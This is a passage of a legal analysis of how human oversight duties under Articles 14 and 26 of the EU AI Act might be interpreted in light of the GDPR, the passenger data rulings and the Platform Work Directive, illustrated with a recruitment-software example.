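The main obstacle to using the other laws to interpret the AI Act is that it regulates a product and the organisations that make or use it, while they mostly give rights to individuals or regulate a service. Fazlioglu (2026), in *EU AI Act*, describes the Act as product safety regulation that includes a concern for individual rights, whereas the GDPR protects rights directly.

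Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier explain in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that product safety law measures harm against an acceptable level of risk, while fundamental rights law requires an assessment of what is proportionate for the individual. Suppose recruitment software ranks 5,000 applicants and treats 50 of them unfairly. A provider might regard this 1 per cent error rate as acceptable, but each of the 50 can still claim that the employer discriminated against them, and the employer cannot use the low error rate as a defence.

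The provider also lacks control over much of what the other laws regulate. It can design the recruiter's screen, but it does not choose the recruiter, set her workload or decide whether she gets a bonus. It is therefore easier to use the other laws to interpret Article 26, which applies to deployers, than Article 14. A deployer is often a police force, employer or platform that the other laws already regulate.

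The AI Act regulates products, but Article 1 also lists the protection of fundamental rights among the Act's purposes, and Article 14 includes risks to those rights among the risks that oversight must address. A court that read the oversight rules purely as technical safety requirements would leave out part of the Act's purpose.

The penalties are another reason for caution. A company that breaches Article 14 or 26 risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover. It should be able to foresee which conduct can lead to a fine, and a provider of medical software can hardly be expected to look for its duties in the Platform Work Directive.

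### When lawmakers leave something out

A stricter duty in another law can also support the opposite inference. If EU lawmakers knew how to impose such a duty and did not include it in the AI Act, they may have left it out on purpose.

| Duty elsewhere | Nearest equivalent in the AI Act |
|---|---|
| A person checks every match (air passenger data) | Two people must confirm a remote biometric identification, with exceptions |
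| A person takes the decision (blocking a platform worker's account) | No general equivalent |
| Rules guide reviewers' decisions (air passenger data) | The provider's instructions must describe the oversight measures |
| The authority documents each review (air passenger data) | Systems must log events, but logs must identify reviewers only for remote biometric identification |
| The platform employs enough overseers (platform work) | Deployers must give overseers "necessary support" |
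| Overseers have protection from reprisals (platform work) | People who report breaches of the Act have protection |

This argument is strongest where the AI Act itself imposes the stricter duty for one use only, because the lawmakers then plainly had the duty in mind and chose where to apply it. A contrast between two laws is weaker evidence. Different ministers and parliamentary committees may have negotiated them, or the negotiators may have assumed that another law already dealt with the problem.

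Drafting history can help to show whether an omission was deliberate. *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (Laux, 2023) compares the Commission's proposal with the changes that the Council and Parliament wanted. Parliament wanted overseers to have "the necessary resources" and not to interfere with a system if this would increase the risks or harm its performance. The final text refers to "necessary support" instead of resources and has no such limit on interference. A court should therefore hesitate to read either of Parliament's changes into the Act.

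Duties in the other laws still apply, so the argument from silence matters mainly for systems that only the AI Act covers, or that the Act covers more strictly than any other law.

### Whether "effective" means more than being able to intervene

Suppose the recruiter can see the ranking of 5,000 applicants, change it and switch the software off, but never does any of these things. Her oversight is adequate if "effective" describes her powers, but if it describes what the oversight achieves, the employer and the provider need to know whether she would notice an unfair ranking.

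The data protection authorities' standard for meaningful involvement under Article 22 GDPR could be used to interpret Article 14 of the AI Act, since it requires a person to have actual influence on the result. The purpose of Article 14 supports a similar reading. *Better together?* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) points out that the article aims to prevent risks, not to preserve human autonomy. A recruiter overseeing a hiring system therefore has to recognise discrimination and act to prevent it, whereas being free to disagree with the system might be enough if the aim were to preserve autonomy.

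Laux and Ruschemeier also reject a purely formal reading. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, they argue that the requirement of effective oversight would become meaningless if nobody assessed whether a warning about automation bias worked. They also warn that, because the Act focuses on this one bias, providers may design systems that encourage overseers to reject too many outputs. A well-qualified applicant could then miss out on an interview.

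Other scholars define effectiveness by the conditions in which the overseer works. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) requires the overseer to have sufficient power over the system, access to the relevant information, self-control and suitable intentions. The legal scholar Melanie Fink, whose 2026 commentary on Article 14 is the subject of Leiden University's *Human in the loop* (2026), judges effectiveness by the overseer's authority, understanding of the system and working environment. The recruiter's power to change the ranking satisfies only part of either definition.

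The wording of Article 14 limits how far a court can use the other laws to interpret it. Systems must be designed so that people *can* oversee them effectively, and a provider cannot guarantee that every recruiter will do so. The GDPR standard also determines whether a ban applies, which is a different function. Importing the SCHUFA test, which looks at how closely people follow the software, would penalise providers of accurate systems, because people have good reason to follow them.

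Laux and Ruschemeier point out that an employer and its supplier can comply with the AI Act even if a decision is still solely automated under the GDPR. In a 2021 opinion, the EU's data protection authorities suggested that qualified human oversight could ensure respect for Article 22 of the GDPR. Oversight can do so if the overseer takes a meaningful part in individual decisions, but the AI Act does not generally require that.

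The AI Act itself gives grounds for requiring tests, so there is less need to borrow from the other laws. Article 9 requires providers to test high-risk systems to ensure that they comply with the Act's design requirements, including Article 14. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes tests ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments. A checklist could confirm that the ranking software has an override button and a warning, while an experiment could show whether recruiters correct a ranking that wrongly puts every applicant with a career break at the bottom.

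There is therefore strong support, mainly in the AI Act itself, for reading "effective" oversight as more than a formal ability to intervene. The case for requiring experiments with users is moderate, and becomes stronger as the potential harm increases. There is little basis for requiring a fixed success rate, since neither Article 14 nor any other law sets one.

### Whether a person must look at each case

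In *'Human oversight' in the EU artificial intelligence act*, Enqvist (2023) describes the Commission's proposal as the first general requirement of human oversight of AI in European law. Because the requirement is general, it is difficult to read into it a duty from the other laws to examine individual cases. Article 14 covers software that ranks job applicants, but it also covers AI that helps to control a water supply, where there may be no decision about a particular person to review.

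The rule on air passenger data is the clearest model for individual review because a person must check every match before the police receive it. The argument for reading the AI Act the same way is that harm to fundamental rights happens to individuals. A supervisor who examines 100 of the 5,000 job applications may find that the software penalises career breaks, but the other applicants still need someone to correct their rankings.

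Laux distinguishes first-degree overseers, who can change a decision before the organisation makes it, from second-degree overseers, who correct decisions afterwards, for example by examining logs. Article 14 of the AI Act seems to allow both. *Judges-in-the-loop?* considers judges who use AI to support their decisions and review each of its outputs. These judges are first-degree overseers because judging individual cases is already their job, whereas an engineer who monitors a water system has a different task.

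The two-person rule for remote biometric identification is strong evidence that Article 14 does not impose a general duty to check each case. Lawmakers introduced individual verification as an additional measure for that use. If Article 14 already required someone to examine every output, they would probably have written the rule as an increase from one person to two. Article 14 also requires oversight to match the system's risks, autonomy and context, which suggests that the arrangements should vary.

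Some technical documents are stricter. Laux cites ISO/IEC TR 24368, an international report on the ethics of AI, which calls for a qualified person to authorise the automated decisions of high-risk systems. The report is not a harmonised standard under the AI Act, and its use of "high-risk" need not match that in EU law. It may influence companies, but it is weak evidence of what the EU legislators meant.

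The passenger data rules are therefore weak evidence of a general duty of individual review. The requirement that oversight match the risk can still make individual review necessary for particular uses. If AI software assesses the credibility of asylum applications, a mistake may lead to someone's deportation, and the evidence of the mistake may be in that applicant's file, so monitoring average error rates would not be enough. For the recruitment software, an employer might reasonably combine sampling with individual review of borderline applications, because reading all 5,000 for five minutes each would take about 417 hours, or more than ten weeks of full-time work.

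### Written criteria and records

In the passenger data case, the Court required clear rules for reviewers, objective criteria and documentation of each review. If the same requirements applied under the AI Act, a deployer would have to specify in advance when an overseer should accept or reject an output, and record what the overseer did.

There is a good practical case for keeping records, because without them an employer cannot tell whether recruiters read the applications or simply accepted the ranking. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier expect experts to rely on technical documentation and the timing of decisions to assess whether overseers deferred too readily to a system.

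Lazcoz and de Hert (2022), in *Humans in the GDPR and AIA governance of automated and algorithmic systems*, give a more general reason. They see human intervention less as an individual right than as part of an organisation's duty to show that it complies with the law. People affected by a decision often know nothing about the employee whose involvement takes it outside Article 22 GDPR, and they have no specific right to learn who that employee is. Lazcoz and de Hert therefore want organisations to use data protection impact assessments to plan the intervention and keep checking that it is meaningful. They thought this approach suited the proposed AI Act better than one based on individual rights.

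Written criteria are harder to borrow than records. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a provider that treats selection as unfair if one group's success rate is below 80 per cent of the most successful group's. If an employer invites three of ten women and four of ten men, the women's rate is 75 per cent of the men's, which is unfair by the provider's criterion, but inviting one more woman would make the rates equal. The overseer has to apply EU discrimination law, which does not depend on a single percentage, so the provider's threshold cannot bind her.

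Criteria can still help if they set out what the overseer should examine but leave the decision open. The recruiter could have instructions to look at career breaks, compare similar applicants and give a short reason for each change. But the AI Act does not expressly require such instructions. It requires logs to identify reviewers only for remote biometric identification, which also suggests that lawmakers did not want the same record for every high-risk system.

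How far the passenger data rules carry over to the AI Act probably depends on who uses the system. The Court derived those rules from a directive read in the light of the Charter rights to privacy, data protection and non-discrimination. A public authority that uses AI to screen large numbers of people interferes with the same rights, so the inference that the rules apply to it is fairly strong, although the duty would come more from the Charter than from Article 14. For a private employer, the inference is moderate for basic records, which help to prove that oversight works, and weak for detailed criteria.

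Laux would go further and design oversight on the assumption that overseers may be incompetent or have the wrong incentives. His principles include justification, transparency, collective decisions and limited terms of office. An employer could apply the last two by having two recruiters review difficult cases and changing the reviewers every year. These are sensible ways to make oversight more effective, but the AI Act does not require them for all high-risk systems.

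### What competence, training and authority require

The phrase "competence, training and authority" is where another law can best help interpret the AI Act. The AI Act uses it in Article 26 for overseers in general and in Article 14 for the people who confirm biometric matches. The Platform Work Directive also uses it, for people who oversee and evaluate automated systems.

The phrase "competence, training and authority" seems to have moved from the AI Act to the Platform Work Directive. As Laux notes, a recital in the Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act already required overseers to have the necessary "competence, training and authority". The Commission used the same words when it proposed the Directive in December 2021, and the EU institutions then negotiated both laws during much of the same period. Overseers also have similar jobs under the two laws, so the reasoning in *Vapenik*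 fits better than that in *Pillar Securitisation*.

"Authority" should mean nearly the same thing in the Platform Work Directive and the AI Act. Under the Directive, it includes the power to override automated decisions, and Article 14 of the AI Act lists the ability to disregard, override or reverse an output. A recruiter who has to ask the software's supplier for permission to change a ranking would lack the necessary authority under either law.

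This does not mean that the overseer must always have the last word. Laux compares aircraft in which the flight system can override the pilot to prevent an error with aircraft in which the pilot can override the system. He thinks the first design is harder to reconcile with Article 14, but possibly acceptable for some steps in a complex system. Article 14 leaves some room for this, because it requires the overseer to have the abilities it lists only "as appropriate and proportionate". The Platform Work Directive was not written for systems that have to react within a second, so its clearer rule on overriding decisions should not decide such cases.

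"Competence" and "training" depend more on the task. Someone who evaluates a delivery platform's system needs to understand working conditions and discrimination. A radiologist who oversees diagnostic software needs medical knowledge, and a recruiter needs to know how the ranking works and which differences between applicants matter for the job. A court can borrow the principle that the overseer must be able to do the work, but not the content of the training. The AI Act does not require a general qualification or certificate.

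The deployer's training should probably cover automation bias, even though the Act mentions it only in the provider's duties. Laux and Ruschemeier argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that Article 26 should be read with Article 14, because deployers control many causes of the bias, including workload. This is convincing for training, but a duty to limit workload would fit better under "necessary support", since even a competent, well-trained recruiter lacks the time to review 600 applications properly in a day. Fink similarly warns that organisations set officials up for failure when they hold them responsible for decisions but give them too little time or understanding to influence the result.

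The case for borrowing from the other laws is therefore strong for "authority" and moderate for "competence" and "training". The Platform Work Directive's duty to employ enough overseers is harder to carry over, because lawmakers wrote it separately from those three words, so "competence" cannot simply include it. But in an extreme case, a deployer with too few overseers would fail to provide the support that Article 26 of the AI Act requires.

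### Whether the overseer needs protection from reprisals

Suppose the recruiter often changes the ranking, and her manager refuses her a bonus because she works more slowly than colleagues who accept the ranking. If she worked for a delivery platform and oversaw its automated management of couriers, the Platform Work Directive would require national law to protect her from such treatment. Article 26 of the AI Act contains no similar rule.

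The first argument for borrowing this protection is that an overseer needs "authority", and an employee has little real authority to overrule the software if she loses money whenever she does. The protection also serves the purpose of Article 14, because an overseer who is afraid to intervene is unlikely to prevent much harm. Finally, penalising an overseer for doing her job clearly denies her the "necessary support".

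Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act do not expressly protect overseers from dismissal or other adverse treatment, and there is an unusually strong argument that this omission means they give no such protection. The Commission's platform work proposal of December 2021 included that protection while the AI Act was still under negotiation, and the GDPR has long forbidden organisations to dismiss or penalise their data protection officers for performing their tasks. EU lawmakers evidently use express words when they want to protect people in such positions.

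The AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower protection to people who report breaches of the Act. If the recruiter reports that her employer ignores the provider's oversight instructions, she may be protected from reprisals, provided she meets the conditions in the whistleblower rules. Moving an applicant from 400th to 40th place does not in itself count as reporting a breach.

A court should therefore distinguish the employee's rights from the deployer's duties. The argument that she can sue under the AI Act for her lost bonus is weak. There is a moderate case that an employer who systematically punishes overrides fails to give overseers the authority and support that Article 26 requires. A regulator could act against the employer on that basis, but the employee would need a claim under employment law to recover the bonus. Member states can create such a claim, because the AI Act lets them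 adopt rules more favourable to workers.

### The planned joint guidance

The Commission and the EDPB are preparing guidelines on how the AI Act and data protection law apply together. *DMA and GDPR*, a notice from Croatia's data protection authority (AZOP), reports that the EDPB was working on them with the Commission's AI Office by October 2025. In a joint opinion on the AI Act amendments, the EDPB and EDPS expected the guidelines in 2026. In *EU guidance on AI Act, GDPR interplay won’t wait for amendments*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in March that a draft for consultation would follow in the coming months.

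No draft appears to have been published by early December. Pliauškaitė does not mention one in *Notes from the IAPP Europe*, a survey of EU digital policy in November 2026. Roccia wrote in *A view from Brussels* that the final version could come by the end of the year, but that now seems unlikely if the Commission and the EDPB still have to hold a consultation.

Gintarė Pažereckaitė, a legal officer at the EDPB, said at a conference in Dublin that the guidelines would cover transparency, risk assessments, bias detection and accountability, with concrete examples. Slides from that conference, IAPP's *AI Act and GDPR Interplay* (2026), also list AI decision-making among the topics. The guidelines could therefore explain when an overseer under the AI Act is involved enough for a decision to fall outside Article 22 GDPR. They are less likely to settle whether overseers need protection from reprisals,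 which is mainly a question of employment law.

The section on risk assessments may be the most useful for human oversight. Some deployers must carry out both a fundamental rights impact assessment under the AI Act and a data protection impact assessment under the GDPR. According to Roccia, the guidelines could allow them to combine the two in one document. A public employment service could then test its recruitment software once with the staff who will use it, and rely on the results under both laws. It would have to test both whether staff take a meaningful part in individual decisions and whether they can detect and correct problems in the system as a whole.
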